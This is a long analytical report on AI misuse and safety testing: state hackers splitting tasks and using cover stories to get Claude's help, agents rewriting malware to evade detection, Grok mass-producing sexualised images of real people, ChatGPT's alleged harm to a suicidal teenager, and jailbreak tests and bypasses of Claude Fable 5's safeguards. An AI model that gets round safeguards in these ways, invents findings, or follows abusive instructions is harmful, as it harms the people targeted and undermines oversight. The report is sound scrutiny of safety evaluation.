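The espionage operation was better organised. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, each legitimate-looking by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security companies, much as the extortionist had done. Anthropic had known about the earlier case since June, yet a similar story still worked on Claude in an operation the company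 detected in September.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The system made several requests a second at its busiest.

This percentage measures how the attackers divided the work, not how much of the damage depended on Claude. The state-sponsored group could have assigned more people to the job, and it relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude probably contributed mainly speed and scale. It also created work for the operators, who had to check its output because it sometimes invented findings or reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

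Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the attackers in the third case to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. When a security product detected one of their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program and tested it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders usually slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, so this method could let attackers recover faster than defenders can respond. The attackers also used AI to run phishing campaigns, execute commands on victims' systems, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

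Anthropic stopped all three operations too late to prevent serious thefts. In the espionage case, it took ten days after detection to map the full operation, banning accounts as it found them. It has not disclosed when any of the three began, so the delay before detection is unknown. In a separate case in the 2026 report, criminals used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Key theft is hard to spot because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

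After the extortion case Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity, and after the espionage case it improved its classifiers for hacking. Both changes fit OpenAI's argument that labs learn from real use, but they also suggest that the safeguards in place when people gained access were not designed for this kind of misuse. In both 2025 reports Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective", but it published no count of the attempts they had stopped. All the hacking cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models; the company found none that used the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

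The early refusal tests did not predict these operations, but that doesn't make their results wrong. GPT-4 may well have refused 82 percent more reliably than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's prompts, and Claude 2 may have been twice as harmless as its predecessor on Anthropic's. Both tests covered older models and direct requests, while the attackers used cover stories and divided their work into harmless-looking pieces. The red-teamers' finding that GPT-4 was little use for breaking into networks may also have been correct in 2023, but it did not show what a newer model could do by 2025.

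### When a refusal works

A refusal doesn't always prevent the harm. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used Chinese AI models running on the operators' own systems.

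This refusal would count as a success in a refusal test, and it did succeed in that OpenAI's model did not plan the campaign, but it seems to have hindered the operators little. The user could also keep using ChatGPT for paperwork, since editing a status report isn't a forbidden request. OpenAI's investigators learned about the campaign from those edits, so they learned more than they would have if the company had closed the account at the first refusal.

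The same report gives reasons not to assume that AI-written propaganda works. A network linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media operation, used ChatGPT to write batches of social media posts. Some posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the accounts that posted them were.

### How far outsiders can check these accounts

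Outsiders have confirmed little of Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign. The report named no victims and listed none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could look for. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic's report partly answers this objection, because the attackers had built their own software around Claude and Claude still gave them false results. But outsiders can't verify the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, because only Anthropic holds the records behind it.

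The Russian-linked case is easier to check. Anthropic published technical traces and noted that Microsoft had described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. This supports the claim that the attacks took place but does not confirm what Claude contributed. Press coverage added no further check, since CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's account. The headline fits some cases better than others, because the most extensive operation appears to have been run by a state.

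In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, Nahema Marchal and colleagues analysed about 200 cases of misuse that news media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common tactics involved imitating real people or fabricating evidence, often to influence public opinion or make money. In roughly nine cases out of ten, people used a generator's ordinary features rather than attacking its safeguards.

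The study and the threat reports differ partly because journalists can't see a hacker's conversation with a chatbot, and partly because Anthropic selects new and serious cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind sells AI models, but its researchers used public reports that others can examine. The study can't confirm or refute the three operations, which all came later, and many of its cases involved images or audio. It does support the suspicion that refusal tests miss much of the problem, because a person who uses a generator's ordinary features for fraud may never make a request that it should refuse.

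### Harm to users in long conversations

Threat reports cover people who use a model against others, but lawsuits have also alleged harm to users. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That November, seven more lawsuits accused the company of causing psychological harm, four of them over suicides.

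These are allegations, and even full transcripts could not show what would have happened without the chatbot. But the two sides' main factual claims are compatible, because a model can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. A test that scored each reply separately would give that model a high average, since it would record 100 successes and only a few failures.

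On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when somebody first mentions suicide, but break OpenAI's rules many messages later. One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a long, intimate conversation is very different from the short examples labs use to train refusals.

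OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-4 about self-harm, and the system card shows the launch version responding to one such question by urging the user to talk to a professional or somebody they trust. That was a reply to a single message, and the card's main text describes no test of long conversations. It does discuss dependence on the model, mostly in the sense of trusting its answers too much or losing skills. OpenAI advised developers to consider how a model's tone and apparent personality might affect users, and it needed to do the same.

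Later testing came somewhat closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes 65 red-teamers who held spoken conversations of several turns, some about self-harm, with near-final versions of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. But they were professionals looking for flaws in a new voice feature, and their test sessions bore little resemblance to months of daily use by a lonely teenager. Anthropic had warned people not to rely on Claude 2 for mental health, but the warning did not show how the model would respond if they did.

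OpenAI had reason to look for the problem earlier, since its former safety lead, Steven Adler, recalls that the company was already worried about users' attachments to chatbots in 2021. The public release of ChatGPT then gave OpenAI far more conversations to learn from than any trial could have. OpenAI still described the weakness publicly only after almost three years and a lawsuit, though its staff may have known about it for some time. This delay is the most serious evidence against relying on public use to find problems, because the users most at risk may be the least likely to report a bad answer.

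Age checks were also slow to arrive. In April 2023 OpenAI required users to be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, and said it was looking into ways to verify this. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) shows that in October 2025 it was still building a system to estimate users' ages. By then it had introduced parental controls, which could alert parents to signs of self-harm, and was switching conversations that showed acute distress over to models it considered better at handling them.

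That month OpenAI also reported a test of the weakness it had acknowledged. The company assembled long, difficult conversations based on real situations in which a model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable. This test was much more relevant than a refusal rate on single prompts, though OpenAI wrote it and judged the results.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got less reassuring results when it sent risky prompts to two of OpenAI's models. DIGIT reports that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99 percent of cases, and the older GPT-4o in 9 percent. GPT-5 also answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, and often placed a warning beside the dangerous information. These results come from testers' demonstrations, not incidents. Still, an invitation to keep talking can matter a great deal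 to somebody in distress, and refusal tests don't measure whether a reply includes one.

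## The opening of Grok's image tools, and what xAI published about their safety

OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal tests missed a lot, but outsiders could read and criticise the results. At the end of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was letting anyone on the social network X alter other people's photographs for free, and it appears to have published no test of how safe this was. xAI also owned X, so the same company made and distributed the pictures.

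ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine* dates Aurora, the image model behind xAI's chatbot Grok, to December 2024. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual material, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). X users could also reply to somebody's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and the Grok account would publicly post the altered picture. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) says X first offered these features free, with daily limits.

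The exact date photo editing began is unclear. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the feature to 29 December 2025, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests to undress people increased throughout that month.

### What xAI and X had published

In August 2025, the month "spicy" mode appeared, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework*. It covered malicious use, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. xAI listed tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as virology questions and hacking challenges. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. The filters xAI described were for weapons of mass destruction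 and cyberterrorism, and none of the listed tests or thresholds concerned images.

The version xAI (2025) issued on 30 December kept the same tests and thresholds. In a June 2026 update, xAI (2026) named cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks it assessed. The company does not seem to have published a system card for its image tools. It may have tested them without publishing the results.

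In both 2025 frameworks, xAI claimed that it monitored public use of Grok on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to the kinds of risks they discussed. The frameworks did not discuss image abuse in detail, so xAI could argue that the claim never covered it.

X had a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not mention Grok. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code, which commits companies to identify risks from child abuse material and from intimate images made without consent.

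xAI therefore had reason to look for this problem, though perhaps not the staff. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child abuse material in their work.

### The surge

On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. Three days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

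On 2 January, Grok's account posted that there had been "isolated cases" of pictures showing minors in minimal clothing and that xAI was "urgently fixing" its safeguards, according to Reuters (2026). News organisations quoted such posts much as they would quote a spokesperson, but the model normally writes them, so they are poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

*Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics study (Bouchaud, 2026), found recognisable public figures in only 6 percent of the images. In one case, a teenager asked for a harmless picture of herself, and other users replied with sexual instructions, which Grok followed.

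Grok almost certainly made these pictures, because the Grok account posted them. The evidence is weaker for the worst material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum, but only the users' claims connect those pictures to Grok.

### Counting the images

Outsiders could count the posts because they were public, unlike pictures made in a private chat. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, had a Google model describe each one, and checked 100 by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's output.

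Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that tested GPT-5, took a random sample of 20,000 images and labelled them with help from an AI tool. The CCDH had a stake in the findings because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk's side appealed.

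| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None given |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January, scaled up to 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
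| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |

The CCDH's total for sexualised images is 1.2 million higher than the newspaper's, and its longer period explains little of the difference. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the CCDH's 11 days and 4.4 million in the newspaper's nine. At the newspaper's rate of 41 percent, the extra 200,000 images would add about 80,000 sexualised ones.

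Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The newspaper counted only women and chose a conservative figure. The CCDH also counted men and children, and according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

Neither estimate measures consent. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total may include invented people and pictures users requested of themselves. Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of replies calling on Grok were under another person's post. That suggests few people were asking for pictures of themselves, but the figure covers every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions.

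Oh found the highest share of sexual images but a fairly low number per hour. Her figures imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the newspaper's imply an average of more than 20,000. Either she studied a quiet day or her data missed many posts. Her hourly count of sexual images was still far above the average of 79 that she found for the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes. That comparison covers volume but not severity, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce full nudity on X.

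Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI content, gave a much lower estimate. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) quotes its December figure of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute. Copyleaks made this estimate before most of the surge and tried to count only images made without consent.

Sampling error hardly affects the CCDH's main estimate of 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw count as 12,995 out of 20,000, and with a sample that large, chance would shift the estimate by only about 30,000 either way.

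The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling mistakes could affect the estimate as much, because a tool that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images would add 20 false cases to the sample. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted by South West Londoner, called the sample "manually reviewed", which should have removed many of these mistakes.

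Bouchaud's sample suggests a lower number than the CCDH's estimate. About 2 percent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but only 30 of the 20,000 showed them in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. The difference between the two estimates is too large to be due to chance, but most of Bouchaud's period fell before the surge, and the CCDH also counted sexual poses, so both studies may be accurate about what they measured.

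Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the evidence because 23,000 is a central estimate and the CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal. But all these counts leave out images that people made privately on Grok's own website and app.

### The restrictions and their gaps

X first restricted the tool on 9 January, 12 days after the Grok account's apology, by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers to stop anonymous users from abusing it. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), deepfake expert Henry Ajder objected that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said the change made creating unlawful images "a premium service".

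People found other gaps the same day. Bloomberg Law reported that the separate Grok app still generated images for free, and Futurism reported that the website did too. Subscribers could keep generating images as before. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for that status, had already accounted for 22 percent of image generation on X. The limit could therefore have removed at most 78 percent of it, and less if anyone subscribed to keep using the tool.

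On 14 January X announced two further restrictions, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. X would also stop users from generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

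AI Forensics' figures suggest that X's changes had a large effect on the Grok account. The share of its images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. X had probably begun tightening the safeguards before it announced them, though the restriction to subscribers had also changed who made requests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

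The January restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Those conversations may not have been typical, but they show that people could still get far more explicit material from the app and website than the Grok account had posted on X.

X was also slow to remove images Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget adds that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

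A later Reuters investigation, cited by The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a Grok Imagine video altered to show Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, dancing in a bikini. These examples show that the safeguards could still fail, but not how often they did.

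### Regulators and courts

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the first restriction. Official inquiries in Britain and the EU have taken much longer.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. It can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 October Ofcom said it was now deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X has since changed its systems, and Ofcom is concentrating on illegal content and how X handles complaints.

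The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, when Vergnolle described the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Digital Services Act at all. The Commission can fine X up to 6 percent of its annual revenue. But AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, where people could make the most explicit pictures, so a decision against X might not affect those services. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

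California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on 14 January that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. St. Clair sued xAI the same month over explicit deepfakes of her. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse sued the company in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). A trial could force xAI to disclose what it had tested before it opened the tools.

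### How xAI and Musk defended the tools

Musk mainly held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". TechSpot reported that a spokesperson for X told reporters the company removed such material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary. When X announced its January restrictions, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", to Nolan's request for comment.

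xAI has acted on this view in at least one case. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child abuse material and explicit deepfakes, according to OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026). He was already under arrest when xAI sued.

Stability AI had also put the responsibility on users, but unlike Stability AI, xAI ran its model on its own servers. It could therefore have refused the requests, and in January it did block many of them. Punishing users also works poorly for pictures that are humiliating but not clearly illegal, such as an adult in a bikini. According to Indicator, X's safety statement focused on child abuse material, although many countries also prohibit fake intimate images of adults. On 7 and 8 January, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's features and user growth.

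A better defence is that rival tools can do the same thing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people can misuse generators from Google and OpenAI in this way, or use Photoshop with more effort. In the tests described by IBTimes UK, Google's Gemini refused one request but fulfilled another. This supports the claim that such pictures were possible without Grok, but it is a much weaker answer to the scale of the abuse, because editing on X was free, took one sentence, and showed the result to the victim and everyone reading the conversation.

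### Whether a published test would have prevented the harm

xAI made no specific public claim about the safety of its image tools, so there is nothing to call borne out or contradicted. The closest is X's rating of child abuse material as a low risk. The CCDH's 101 images are hard to reconcile with that rating, but X had left Grok out of the assessment.

A simple test would almost certainly have exposed the weakness, because users didn't need a jailbreak. If Grok complied with half of all plain requests to undress an adult in a photograph, a tester who made ten would have had a 99.9 percent chance of seeing at least one succeed. The test would have been legal with photographs of consenting adults.

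It is much less certain that xAI would have acted on the result. The company had chosen to offer a sexual mode, and it kept photo editing open to everyone for more than a week after the misuse became public, so it might also have launched the feature after a failed private test.

This one case also cannot separate the effect of the missing safety evidence from the effects of the release's other unusual features. Grok's editing was free, the results were public by default, and the owner of the network promoted the feature to his followers. OpenAI also published no filter test when it allowed edits of real faces in 2022, but unlike Grok, its tools did not post the results under the victim's own messages.

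Publishing a failed test could have given regulators and campaigners a reason to object before the pictures spread. But they already had some warning, since anyone who read X's risk reports could see that they left out Grok. Ofcom and Bonta opened their investigations only after millions of the images had appeared.

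## Jailbreak tests before the wide release of Claude Fable 5 and its rivals

xAI appears to have published no safety test of Grok's image tools before it opened them to everyone on X. In June 2026 Anthropic published the results of several tests when it opened a far more dangerous model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Three days later a US government order led the company to withdraw it. Most of the tests concerned jailbreaks, because the underlying model was an expert hacker and Anthropic was relying on safeguards to keep that ability from the public.

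### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

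The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found Claude Mythos Preview unusually capable at cyberattacks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By early June, about 200 firms reportedly had access (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

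Anthropic hoped to release such models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less damage. The process took nine weeks from closed preview to public release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
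| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, with risky requests going to a weaker model |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations, after government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone, with a stricter hacking filter |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | Everyone, with a looser biology filter |

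### A weaker model for risky requests

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards, and only to organisations it already trusted. Fable 5 came with classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on its answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier detects a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told.

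The user still gets an answer after a false alarm, which makes it much less annoying. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Opus 4.8, the weaker model, is still fairly good at hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that, without its own safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80 percent of a set of known software flaws from a general description, but 1 percent with the safeguards on. On a test of writing complete attacks, it scored about 5 out of 16, compared with about 10 for Mythos Preview.

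Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". The safeguards were meant to leave attackers no better off than they already were, not to make Fable useless to them. Developers have made similar marginal-risk arguments for open language models, but this one holds only while the classifiers work.

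### The evidence for a general release

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It reported five main results on hacking.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hacking tasks | Fable made no progress on any | Nobody tried to evade the safeguards |
| An outside partner's harmful requests, sent one at a time | Fable complied with none, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques | Public techniques are the easiest to prepare for |
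| An automated attacker with up to 400 turns | Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models | Most of the tasks were simple |
| A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours | Attackers may have more skill or patience |
| Outside red-teamers on long tasks | No universal jailbreak, but AISI had made progress towards one | AISI had only a brief testing period |

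These tests are much more relevant than the refusal rates labs published in 2023, because in most of them people or programs tried to get around the safeguards. The outside partner's test, which is the most like an old refusal test, shows that Fable was hard to misuse with a direct request or a trick copied from the internet, methods that probably account for most casual attempts.

Anthropic ran the standard hacking tasks with the classifiers set to block risky requests outright, whereas the public version passed such requests to Opus 4.8. The result therefore shows that the classifiers recognised the tasks, but it doesn't rule out that users of the public version could get help with them.

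Anthropic was unusually candid about AISI's progress and the likelihood that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, but it said less about smaller failures. CyberScoop noted on launch day that the company had not said whether testers had found partial jailbreaks, which work only in limited circumstances. The omission soon mattered because the dispute with the government was about a bypass that Anthropic considered partial.

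Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security vendor 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Fable's lower number supports Anthropic's claim of progress, though 0DIN lost access before it had finished testing. The count also doesn't distinguish jailbreaks that help with real attacks from those that only produce rude jokes.

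Anthropic had commercial reasons to release the model quickly. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Commercial pressure and greater confidence may both have played a part. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, which could reflect either haste or care.

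### What failed attempts can show

Testers in the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. This is good evidence that people like them need more than a few hundred hours on average to find one, but it can't show that they need 10,000. If they found one every 333 hours on average, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

The public can spend 1,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards very quickly. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If it had 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour attacking the safeguards, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. At a rate of one universal jailbreak every 333 hours, they would find about six, and each discoverer could share the method with others.

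This calculation treats all hours as equal, but 500 people who each try for two hours will probably miss an attack that takes one expert 40 hours to develop. The launch post doesn't include the number of people who took part in the bounty or how long each of them spent, so readers can't tell whether the 1,000 hours came from many short attempts or a few long ones.

AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

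Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI had broken the safeguards of every leading model it had tested. The time this took varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. The time an expert team needs is therefore a better measure of progress than whether the team succeeds. By that measure, AISI's partial success against Fable in a brief test was probably more informative than the bounty hunters' failure in 1,000 hours. It suggested that a skilled team could develop a universal jailbreak, though perhaps with considerable effort.

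Anthropic's actual claim allowed for this, since the company wanted to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly to develop that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Whether that works depends on how fast attackers find a jailbreak and how fast Anthropic notices, and the tests measured only the first. To notice attacks faster, Anthropic began keeping all customers' Fable traffic for 30 days, even for business customers who would have preferred otherwise. But its launch post included no test of how quickly its staff could spot a successful attack. After first detecting the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, they had needed ten days to map it.

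### The order of 12 June

The first serious challenge came on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

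The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials told Axios they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it. A source close to the company also said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

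At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

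Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work on a fix. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, judged the first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then made further changes. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

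Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would return the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. A persistent user might still get through, but Anthropic said the few answers the classifier failed to block weren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and dozens of blocked attempts from one account ought to attract attention.

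### Two readings of the bypass

The government presented the episode as Anthropic's failure to respond to a real danger. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". IAPP, citing Politico, quotes another official who called the controls "a last resort".

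Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and its results ordinary. It tested other models on the same flaws and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable, could write the same exploit demonstration.

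Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She argued that defenders need this kind of help from AI models. Her view is useful because few outsiders had seen the report, although it was Anthropic that had shown it to her. Other security experts wrote in an open letter that competing models had the same weakness.

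Anthropic's comparison is convincing about the flaws that Amazon's researchers found, but less so about what else the bypass might have revealed. Suppose Fable, with its safeguards bypassed, finds 20 flaws in a large program, and weaker models would miss one of them. If researchers published ten of the 20 at random, there would be an even chance that weaker models could find all ten. A match on a few flaws is therefore weak evidence that the bypass would never expose abilities that weaker models lack.

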